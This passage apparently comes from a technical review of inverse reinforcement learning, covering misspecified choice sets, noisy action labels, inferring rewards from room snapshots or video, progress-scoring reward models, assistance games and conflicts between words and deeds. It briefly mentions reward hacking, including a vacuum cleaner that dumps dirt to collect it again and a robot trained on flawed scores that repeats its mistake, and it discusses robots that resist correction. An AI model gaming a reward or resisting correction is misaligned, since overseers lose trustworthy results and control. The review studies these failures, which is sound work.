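The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain, as long as the person would demonstrate the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero under this condition if each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. But real mistakes may tend to go one way, since people overlook packets on a shelf far more often than they mistakenly see packets that aren't there.

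In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person can take only two paths, both long and full of lava, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contains that path, leaves out the worse one and adds several shorter paths with less lava. To the robot, she has picked the worst path available, so it concludes that she likes long walks and lava. This can happen only in the last class. If the assumed set contained everything she rejected, it would include at least one path worse than the one she took, and if she could take the best option, she would have picked it.

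Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options instead of too few. This protects against the worst case, but the inference can still be wrong, as it was when the robot in the peanut example assumed too many options. They also acknowledge that random choice sets are not realistic. In another grid, they modelled a plausible human bias by having the person consider only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed she had also rejected a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because of that one extra option, the robot lost 0.67 points, a third of the goal's value.

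### When the labels are nearly right

Improving a labeller until it makes only small errors does not guarantee that the error in the inferred reward will also be small, as Skalse and Abate show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their theorem applies to any small change in the policy the algorithm observes, whether it comes from occasional wrong labels or from chance variation in a limited sample.

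The theorem applies to any *continuous* behavioural model, such as the Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models. In a continuous model, a small change to the reward function makes only a small change to the policy. Skalse and Abate measure errors in the reward on the scale described earlier, where 1 means that two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. They show that the error in the reward can exceed any value below 1, however small the error in the policy.

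The proof uses people who only slightly prefer one action to another. Suppose a cook prefers checking the knob to turning it by 0.02 points. With α at 1, she turns it 49.5 per cent of the time. If the labeller mistakes 2 per cent of her checks for turns, she appears to turn it 50.5 per cent of the time, and the algorithm infers that she prefers turning it.

Skalse and Abate say that this example is not very worrying by itself, because few people have reward functions so close to zero. But the guarantee still fails if small reward functions are ruled out, because potential shaping can make a reward function's values large without giving anyone a reason to act differently. A person can therefore have a reward function with large values and still be almost indifferent about what to do.

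If the cook really is almost indifferent, a machine that gets her preference backwards does her almost no harm. The scale doesn't reflect this because it adjusts both reward functions to the same size before comparing them. The error matters more if her choices are close to random for some other reason, because a tired cook with a low α may still care a great deal about the sauce.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too can construct a tiny bias that leads to a huge error in the reward, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under an extra condition, they prove that

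average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies

The bound is proportional to the divergence, which measures how far the person's real action probabilities are from those the behavioural model predicts, averaged over the situations she gets into. The number c reflects how sharply the probabilities of her actions respond to changes in the reward.

The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an option that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. But in their experiments, with simulated biases and with real people playing Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the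 inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is false of most real problems, and that it measures the distance between reward functions badly. The second objection explains most of the disagreement. By Hong and colleagues' measure, a preference of 0.02 points for checking is almost the same as one of 0.02 points for turning, but by Skalse and Abate's the two are as different as preferences can be. Both results can therefore be true, and for a cook with clear preferences, Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result is the better guide. It is less reassuring for strong aversions like the one to lit burners, because once nearly all the reported touches are false, a stronger aversion hardly changes the labels and the condition no longer holds.

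### What experiments have measured

No published study appears to have measured how much less accurate an inferred reward function becomes when the action labels are inferred from real video, though several come close.

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, used robots to compare two ways of handling uncertain observations. One robot patrolled a hallway while another hid, worked out the patroller's routine and then tried to slip past. The hidden robot used a range finder when the patroller was in view and a microphone when it wasn't. One version of the hidden robot treated the likeliest state and action at each moment as facts, while the other averaged over all the possible sequences. The averaging version succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with four of ten for the version that used only the likeliest labels and one of ten for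 trying to slip past at a random time. With so few attempts, the difference between seven and four could easily be luck, but in simulations the advantage of averaging grew as the noise increased.

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, used a depth camera to film a person sorting good onions from blemished ones. Their method extends the sum at the start of this section to every possible sequence of states and actions. They estimated that the scene-recognition software was wrong about 30 per cent of the time. A robot that learned from 12 recordings with this method sorted 41 of 50 fake onions correctly, compared with 31 for an older method. However, both methods allowed for the noise, and neither was compared with one that learned from the true actions. Most of the noise also concerned the state, such as whether an onion was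 blemished, rather than the person's actions.

In *MVSA-Net*, Asali, Doshi and Sun (2023) combined several cameras to recognise states and actions for IRL, which they describe as highly susceptible to noise and to people blocking the view. They tested how accurately the system recognised actions, but not how its errors affected the inferred reward. *SA-Net* (2019), which describes an earlier single-camera system, says only that better recognition should help the learning that follows.

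*Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (2020) compares true actions with inferred ones in a simulated pushing task. Both led to good performance, and even labelling every action as zero sped up learning at first, although the final result was worse. But the experiment did not infer rewards from the actions, so it shows how well a robot can learn a task from imperfect labels, not what someone wants.

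The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could run the same IRL algorithm on the same footage twice, once with logged actions and once with inferred ones, and compare the two reward functions. OpenAI's recordings of its Minecraft contractors would suit this well because they include both the frames and the true keypresses.

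## Inferring rewards from images without labelling actions

A researcher who distrusts action labels can try to infer the reward function without them. Bayes' rule requires only the probability of the images under each reward function, and in small enough problems a computer can calculate that without identifying the person's actions.

### A room with an intact vase

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to infer a person's preferences from a single snapshot. In their example, a household robot starts work in a room where its owner, Alice, has been walking about for some time. An intact vase stands in the middle of the room. The robot has no record of Alice's actions, but if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

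Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), turns this thought into a calculation:

P(s₀ | R) = Σₕ P(h | R)

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, and the sum covers every history h that ends in s₀ after a given number of steps, T. The causal entropy model gives the probability of each of Alice's actions. The dynamics, which RLSP has to know, give the probability of the state each action led to. R is a weighted sum of features that the researchers chose by hand, such as the number of broken vases.

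RLSP searches for the weights that make s₀ most likely, taking a prior into account. It starts with a guess and calculates how it would adjust that guess if each history were a recorded demonstration. It then averages these adjustments, counting more likely histories more heavily, and repeats.

In a made-up example, Alice has crossed a room ten times, and walking straight across breaks a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she walks straight across half the time, and it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If she cares enough to go round it 99 times in 100, it has a 90 per cent chance. An intact vase therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by more than 900 to 1, even though nobody saw her cross. A carpet looks much the same however often she walks on it, so its condition is almost no evidence of whether she cares about it.

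Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated grids. In one, the robot's only instruction was to reach a purple door. RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases, and when this was added to its instructions, the robot went around the vase. In another, the robot had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice arrived. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, so the robot picked more. Two rival methods, which discourage a robot from changing things, also saved the vase but left the apples on the trees.

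RLSP can separate the changes Alice caused from all others only because it has a model of the dynamics. One grid contained a toy train that moved by itself, and RLSP correctly inferred no preference about where the train should be. A rival method penalised every difference from the original state, so the robot immediately broke the train, which kept it in place.

RLSP failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. The algorithm was given her starting corner, and no sensible path from there to her goal went near the vase. The vase's survival was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. When the researchers instead made every starting position equally likely, the robot spared the vase, because Alice would have had to walk round it from some of those positions. This behaviour was right, but the reason for it was doubtful, because the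 algorithm treated Alice as having avoided something that had never been in her way. It would also have protected a sandcastle she cared nothing about in the same spot.

The last grid had a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot found one battery and a running train. She may have wanted the train to run, or she may have wanted fewer batteries and used the train to get rid of one. These explanations are nearly indistinguishable from the snapshot, and RLSP gave some weight to both. The robot still correctly put the remaining battery in the train. But in a house with a rubbish bin, a robot with a penalty for batteries might throw the last one away.

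The researcher must also decide how long Alice has been there. RLSP learns little if he assumes too short a time. If he assumes too long a time, it still learns to protect the vase, but two apples after 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares about them. RLSP also can't infer preferences that people did nothing to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of wanting oxygen in the air.

### Learning to simulate the past

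RLSP needs exact dynamics, a good list of features and a complete description of the room, and a photograph of a real kitchen provides none of these. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-chosen features with ones a neural network learned by compressing states into short codes. They also trained networks to work backwards from the present state, guessing the action that led to it and then the state before it.

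The Deep RLSP algorithm generates a possible past that ends in the observed state. It then simulates what someone with the current estimate of the reward function would have done from the start of that past. Features that are more common in the generated past than in the forward simulation get a higher reward. For example, if a vase is intact in the observed state but the simulated person keeps breaking it, the reward for an intact vase goes up.

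The table gives average scores on four simulated control tasks when the algorithm received ten states from an expert's behaviour. The last column is for a simpler method that ignores the past and rewards any state that resembles the average of the ten.

| Task | Expert trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |
| Run forwards (cheetah) | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
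| Run backwards (cheetah) | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

The simpler method did surprisingly well at running and hopping. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single state is a very good specification of running. This makes sense because each state included the speed of every joint. Simulating the past helped more with harder skills. When the observed state showed the cheetah balancing on one front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, while the simpler method learned nothing similar.

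These results still rely on inputs very different from photographs, which don't record joint speeds. Deep RLSP also needs a simulator of the environment, even though it learns the backward dynamics. It could simulate only about ten steps into the past, because errors in the learned models built up.

### Fitting a reward to a sequence of states

Unlike a snapshot, a video can show the whole sequence of states, leaving out only the actions, if the camera captures enough. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for imitating an expert from such videos. One can also fit a reward function to them, provided that the reward depends only on states.

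Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, show why. They use the causal entropy model and ask how to adjust the reward function so that the demonstrator's behaviour becomes more probable. The best direction is

E_D[Σₜ γᵗ ∇R(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_M[Σₜ γᵗ ∇R(sₜ, aₜ)]

where ∇R is the change in the reward function's parameters that would raise R fastest. E_D is an average over the demonstrator's behaviour, and E_M is an average over the behaviour of a simulated person who has the current reward function. The formula therefore raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the simulated person. If R depends only on the state, aₜ disappears from both terms, and a record of the states is enough.

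Suppose a roadside camera shows that the driver from the junction is on the coast road on 73 per cent of evenings. The researcher first simulates a driver who cares only about time, with α at 1, and this simulated driver is on the coast road on 27 per cent of evenings. The researcher then uses the formula to raise the reward for being on the coast road until the two percentages match, which happens when the reward reaches two points. This is the value of the sea view in the original example, and the researcher finds it without any record of which way the driver turned the wheel.

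The dynamics still matter because the simulated driver's choices depend on how often the motorway jams. If it really jams on eight evenings in ten but the researcher's simulation has jams on only one in ten, the researcher will need to add 1.4 points for the sea view to match the choices of even a driver who cares only about time.

In the television example, the method avoids labelling the button presses on the remote control, but we still have to know how reliable the remote is before we can infer whether the viewer likes changing channel.

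The method also assumes that the demonstrator doesn't care how she gets from one state to the next. The woman who lifts a box with her knees bent breaks this assumption if the states record only where the box is.

The missing actions may matter very little for training a robot. Zeng and colleagues fitted rewards to a single demonstration by each of five simulated bodies, once with actions and once without. The policies from state-only rewards scored higher on two bodies and at most about 6 per cent lower on the other three.

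Zeng and colleagues also took a state-only reward from one ant-like robot and used it to train another with different dynamics. The second robot scored 188, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward. *f-IRL* (2020), which fits a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state, scored 156. *IQ-Learn* (2021) scored about −1. Zeng and colleagues explain that IQ-Learn derives rewards from the estimated values of actions, which depend on the first robot's dynamics.

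A real robot can learn the dynamics by moving. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm recordings of a task with no actions or rewards labelled. Their system learns a reward for each pair of successive observations, raising it for pairs from the recordings and lowering it for pairs from the robot's own attempts. It also uses those attempts to learn what the robot's actions do.

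In under 40 minutes, the robot learned to pick up and place an object with 82 per cent success. That figure comes from the best saved version of each run, and the final versions averaged 68 per cent. Behavioural cloning reached 12 per cent with the same number of demonstrations, although it also received the actions. In a block-pushing test where the only input was a camera beside the table, the best versions succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for behavioural cloning.

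In Han and colleagues' experiments, people operated the robot to make the demonstrations, so the demonstrator and the learner had the same body. A film of a human hand would be harder to use, because the robot's attempts would not show what a hand can do. Han and colleagues also judged the learned reward by whether the robot completed the task, and any reward function that differed from it only by potential shaping would pass the same test.

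### Scoring video by how far the task has got

In most recent robotics work, a model receives a video and usually a written task, such as "open the drawer", and outputs a score for how much of the task is done, without modelling the demonstrator's choices.

The easiest way to train such a model is to use the order of the frames. In a video of someone succeeding, later frames usually show more progress, so frame 30 of 100 is labelled 30 per cent complete. No one has to label an action or judge a frame. But if a cook stops to answer the phone, the progress labels keep rising while she talks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, argue that models trained on these labels learn to associate progress with arm movement or the length of the video, and so give rising scores to robots that have stalled or dropped the object.

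Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, tried to correct this with comparisons. They collected more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including kitchen videos. They derived labels for the successful recordings from the order of the frames. The model also learned to pick the better of two videos, where the worse one might be a failed attempt, a recording of a different task, or a successful video with part of it played backwards.

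The results show that a model learns little about telling failure from success from the order of frames alone. The scores of a model trained only on that order had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time in new videos of successes. But on a scale from −1 to 1, it scored only 0.31 at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Training on comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation with time hardly changed, so it is a poor test of whether a model can recognise failure.

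Another approach uses a general vision-language model. One method, GVL, shuffles the frames and asks the model to estimate the progress shown in each. *TOPReward* (2026) points out that GVL works far better with Gemini than with open models, and suggests that the open models may understand the video but be bad at writing down numbers. It therefore uses the probability that the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether the task is complete. In tests by Liang and colleagues, GVL scored 0.19 at ranking attempts and TOPReward 0.13, though both used fairly small models. Overestimation is a known risk with this approach, and *SOLE-R1* (2026) prompts Gemini to be conservative when it is unsure.

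In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the team created some by cutting successful videos short and by pairing complete videos with instructions the robot had not carried out. Without these artificial failures, the smaller of their two models had an average error of 1.45 points instead of 0.85.

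The benchmark has 2,831 videos with human-checked scores. The larger model had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy varied a lot with the robot and the camera angle, even for the best models.

Newer general models do much better. The benchmark in *Yuheng* has 1,101 videos of 90 unfamiliar tasks, and only 40 per cent of the attempts succeed. Some videos show successful attempts but stop halfway, which helps detect models that score every video as if it ended in success. The table gives results for some of the models. "Outcome" is how often the final score falls in the correct third of the scale, and "error" is the average error in estimated progress, in percentage points.

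| Model | Frames from a successful example | Outcome (%) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Astra | Several, with progress marked | 80.9 | 12.0 |
| Yuheng-27B | Several, with progress marked | 78.7 | 9.8 |
| GRM 2.0 8B | First and last | 73.1 | 21.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | None | 57.3 | 18.5 |
| Robometer 4B | None | 54.6 | 22.9 |

Half of the attempts belong in the lowest third, so a model that scored every video zero would get 50 per cent of the outcomes right. RoboReward and Robometer barely beat that. However, the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because they can't accept example frames and had only the written task. The labels also favour Yuheng, whose training data came from the same labelling procedure. GPT-6-Astra had no such advantage, and its result suggests that a strong general model with a good example now needs little special training for this job.

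Recordings of real mistakes are still scarce. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released more than 15 hours of recordings of robots at work, with the mistakes marked. The progress labels used for training fall during each mistake and rise again afterwards. A formula sets how fast they fall, so even in this dataset the amount of progress at any moment is partly a convention.

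### Whose goal the score measures

A progress score measures how well a video matches a goal that someone else has supplied. RoboReward creates artificial failures by pairing a video with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets full marks for that task, partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and the lowest mark if the instruction is to clean the pot. But what the demonstrator wants can't depend on which instruction a researcher types in afterwards. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish IRL, which infers rewards that explain behaviour, from progress models, which score how far a task has advanced.

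If the instruction is "remove the appendix", Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde both get full marks. A vision-language model could first guess the instruction from the video, but the score would then depend on how well the model recognises intentions. Tests have found this ability unreliable, and it would probably fail with Hyde anyway.

Progress scores also don't measure how much anyone values the outcome, so making a cup of tea and rescuing someone both score 100 per cent once finished. Even within one task, Liu and colleagues note that touching a drawer might count as 20 per cent of closing it on one scale and 60 per cent on another, and their model lets the user choose the scale. The scores don't capture the personal trade-offs that IRL tries to infer, such as the driver's willingness to spend 20 extra minutes on the road for a view of the sea.

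An engineer training a robot may not need to know the reward function behind the behaviour on video. She already knows she wants the drawer open, and needs only a measure of which attempts went better. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot with scores from their larger model. The robot's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person judged each attempt. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it rose from 5 to 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with a human judge.

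In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a reward can improve a policy without accurately representing progress. For example, an engineer who has a separate, reliable reward for finishing the task can use the progress score only for potential-based shaping, where an inaccurate score does little harm.

This protection disappears when the score is itself the reward or decides whether the task is finished. Liang and colleagues used both RoboReward and Robometer in this way to train a robot that started with a 20 per cent success rate. The rate rose to 85 per cent with Robometer's scores but only to 55 per cent with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and trained the robot to repeat the mistake.

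## What further evidence can narrow down the reward

Three reward functions fit the behaviour of the woman who walked from the hall to the kitchen and stayed there. She might like being in the kitchen, like arriving in it, or dislike breaking her routine. Watching her on more evenings like that one can't separate these explanations, but watching her in changed circumstances can.

### The same person under different conditions

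Suppose that on some evenings she expects a phone call that will take her out of the house at any moment. Later rewards then count for less, and her discount rate might fall from 0.9 to 0.5. With α still at 1, she now walks from the hall to the kitchen 62 per cent of the time if she likes being in the kitchen, 99 per cent if she likes arriving there, and 71 per cent if she dislikes breaking her routine. At the old discount rate, the figure was 71 per cent in all three cases.

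Cao and colleagues prove that this works more generally. Their formula from earlier gives the reward in terms of the policy, which the researcher knows, and the values of the states, V, which he doesn't. He can write it out once for each set of conditions, marking the second set with a tilde, and subtract one from the other. If she wants the same things in both, the reward cancels:

(1/α) ln[π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)] = Ṽ(s) − V(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γ̃Ẽ[Ṽ(s′)]

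There is one such equation for every action in every state, but only two unknowns per state. If the conditions differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, one of the researcher's assumptions is wrong. For example, she may want different things when she is waiting for a call.

Conditions that differ only slightly do little to narrow down the reward. If her discount rate fell only to 0.89, an error of 0.05 points in the measured advantage of walking over waiting would shift the estimated potential of the kitchen by 5 points, compared with about 0.1 points if the rate fell to 0.5.

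In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the researcher choose the demonstrator's environments. They assume a perfect demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. Experiments can then remove all ambiguity except one: they can't distinguish a reward function from a rescaled copy of it. Amin and Singh regard this difference as no more important than the choice between dollars and cents.

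Amin and Singh use gambles to measure how strongly the demonstrator wants things. The researcher has her choose between pairs of rooms to find her favourite and least favourite, then has her choose between each of the other rooms and a gamble on those two. Suppose her favourite is the kitchen and her least favourite is the cellar. If she keeps the hall when offered a 60 per cent chance of the kitchen and a 40 per cent chance of the cellar, but gives it up when the chance of the kitchen rises to 70 per cent, the hall is worth between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where the cellar is 0 and the kitchen is 1. Each further offer can halve that range.

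Few experimenters have such control over where people end up, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was more than 5 points, even for the best of many mazes and settings. The largest error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many reward functions as possible, compared with 0.97 at best after 25 random mazes.

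A researcher cannot change the environment in recorded video, but ordinary footage does show conditions changing, as when roads close, prices rise or guests arrive early. To use such a change to narrow down the reward, the researcher must see the same person before and after it, know her discount rate and the dynamics in each case, and assume that her reward function stayed the same. In clips of different cooks in different kitchens, both the conditions and the reward function vary. A year of video from one home would fit the theorem's assumptions much better than most uploaded footage.

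### Pooling people who each know a little

Different people's behaviour can be combined if they want the same thing but are good at different parts of achieving it. But if 20 drivers all want to get home quickly and each knows a different short cut, only one of them will take each short cut. An algorithm given the pooled data might then conclude that drivers don't care for short cuts.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid this by looking for reward functions under which every demonstrator does reasonably well. The researcher sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator can miss by behaving imperfectly. The method then discards any reward function that would put a demonstrator over her limit.

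They tested it on a grid with 20 portals that acted as shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew one portal. They scored each inferred reward function by how far from optimal it made the truly best policy look. This error fell from 0.39 to 0.04 as the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20. With a standard method that fits the pooled behaviour, it barely fell, from 0.56 to 0.55.

In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and got the others wrong. A language model trained with Kim and colleagues' method on demonstrations from all five preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

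The limits are hard to set because they depend on how much reward each person misses, measured by the reward function that the researcher is trying to find. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them. A constant reward satisfies every limit, because nobody misses any reward under it. Among the reward functions that satisfy the limits, Kim and colleagues therefore choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor.

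### Someone who knows the machine is learning

The people in these examples act as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows a robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

Learning can be described as a game for two players, now often called an *assistance game*. The person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. If she wants coffee, the robot tries to get it for her rather than coming to want coffee for itself. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to show it.

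In their example, a woman needs paperclips and staples. She can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 points to her and a staple 0.51. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 points on her turn, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

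Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people showing a robot round a map with rewards in several places. Someone acting only for herself went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. Someone teaching the robot visited the other good spots too. Across 500 reward functions, robots that learned from teachers did better on every measure. Teaching therefore helps provide evidence about places the person would otherwise have no reason to go.

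People in most videos aren't teaching a machine, but some are teaching other people. The presenter of a cookery tutorial may tilt the pan towards the camera, repeat a step or show what burnt garlic looks like. An algorithm that assumes she is just making dinner may wrongly infer that she finds tilting the pan and burning garlic rewarding.

### When the robot misjudges the teacher

Assistance games need a behavioural model too, since what the robot should infer depends on whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses it half the time, while a teacher always uses it to show the robot that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes she isn't teaching raises the probability that the grass is forbidden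 from 50 to 67 per cent. A robot that assumes she is teaching becomes nearly certain that it is forbidden, which is overconfident if she wasn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that, under mild conditions, it is worse for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is teaching than to fail to notice that they are. They then used recordings of 60 people moving through small grids. Some of these people knew that a learner would study their route. A robot that never expected teaching learned most accurately from the people who were trying to teach. A robot that expected teaching did slightly worse even with them, though that difference could be due to chance. Milli and Dragan think this is because people vary in how much they teach. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better doesn't necessarily lead to better guesses about their rewards.

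In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply that a robot that ignores teaching can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 75 per cent sure that she wants B. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the probability of A rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it finishes B. It would also finish B if she put the block on top, by adding one at the side. A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to leave no doubt, so it takes a block at the side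 as a request for A.

Both papers can be right. The robot built to treat behaviour as teaching gives a person more control if she knows how it will interpret her actions, but it will infer the wrong goal for someone who wants B and happens to start at the side. Milli and Dragan's warning matters more for a machine that learns from old footage, because nobody in the footage can react to what the machine does next.

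### Assistance with real people

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot must plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a much larger game, in which an assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they have in mind.

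The assistant predicts both the house and the person's next actions, then plans with those predictions. It also learns from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone.

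Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to train the assistant, but the usual behavioural models matched real players poorly. One that approximated Boltzmann-rationality built 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real players built 25 per cent. The simulated person they chose combined planning with imitation of recorded players. This is encouraging for learning a behavioural model instead of assuming one. But the players had a blueprint of the house on their screens, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and the game logged every action.

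### Asking questions

A machine that can interact with people can also ask them questions. It could ask the woman in the house whether she would rather spend a minute walking into the kitchen or a minute sitting in it, ignoring everything that happens afterwards. With α at 1, she will choose sitting 73 per cent of the time if she likes being in the kitchen, almost never if she likes arriving, and half the time if she just dislikes breaking her routine. Her ordinary behaviour can't separate these cases because each action also affects what happens next. The question removes that effect, provided she can ignore it when she answers.

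In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose that a robot should ask for whichever kind of evidence it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In their simulations, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for working out details.

### Words as choices

Jeon and colleagues also offer a way to treat very different kinds of evidence alike. Whatever a person does or says, she has picked one option, c, from a choice set, C. Each option stands for some behaviour by the robot, which they write ψ(c). The Boltzmann-rational model then gives

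P(c | R, C) = exp(α R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(α R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The table applies this to a robot that is about to cross a rug.

| Evidence | What the person did | What she could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Walked round the rug | Taken any other route |
| Comparison | Picked the route round the rug | Picked the other route on offer |
| Correction | Pushed the robot away from the rug | Pushed it somewhere else |
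| Switching off | Stopped the robot at the rug's edge | Let it carry on |
| Instruction | Said "Avoid the rug" | Said something else |
| State of the room | Left the rug clean | Left it dirty |

The options a person passed over affect what her choice means. For example, a robot told to keep out of the water could obey by standing still all day. But if she had wanted it to stand still, she would have told it to, so the robot can infer that she wants it to do something else.

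If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed, a researcher can multiply their probabilities, as with repeated actions. The earlier difficulties still apply. Jeon and colleagues warn that a researcher can easily get an unstated choice set wrong, and that a robot with a bad model of people may end up with a worse reward function than an engineer would have written by hand.

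What people say is especially useful for separating what they want from what they believe. If the driver says "I thought the motorway was closed", that explains why they took the coast road every evening for a week, which would otherwise suggest that they love the sea. A narrated video may contain such remarks, though people seldom explain choices they find obvious.

### When words and deeds conflict

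People also say things that don't match what they do. Bob, the long-term smoker, might say after careful thought that he would rather not smoke, and then light a cigarette. Suppose smoking is worth either 2 points more to him than not smoking or 2 points less, and the researcher initially thinks these equally likely. With α at 1, seeing him smoke one cigarette makes the odds about 7.4 to 1 that he values smoking. If the researcher trusts considered statements more and gives them an α of 2, Bob's statement alone would make the odds about 55 to 1 that he doesn't. Combining the two gives odds of about 7.4 to 1 that he doesn't value smoking.

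After three cigarettes, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that he does. By the end of the week, Bob's statement hardly affects the result. The researcher could treat all the cigarettes as one piece of evidence because they share a cause, or give actions under addiction a much lower α. Either may be sensible, but the formula doesn't determine which is right. The researcher has to decide how far to trust each kind of evidence, and that decision determines what he concludes Bob wants.

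People's words can also mislead, so it isn't always right to trust them over actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that people often misstate their objectives. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. People also choose words for their effect on the listener. A guest may praise the soup to please the cook, but a robot whose choice set contains only opinions about the soup will conclude that he likes it.

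Steinhardt and Evans mention choices made after reflection as a possible guide to people's values. Such choices avoid some of these problems, but they are rare on video, which mostly doesn't show the thinking behind them.

### Assumptions from human writing

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't supply the assumptions needed to separate wants from mistakes. Human writing might supply them, because novels, court reports and advice columns are full of explanations of what people did in terms of what they wanted, believed and got wrong. A language model trained on such writing should assign a much higher probability to a driver liking to get home early than to her liking to get home late and always picking the worst route.

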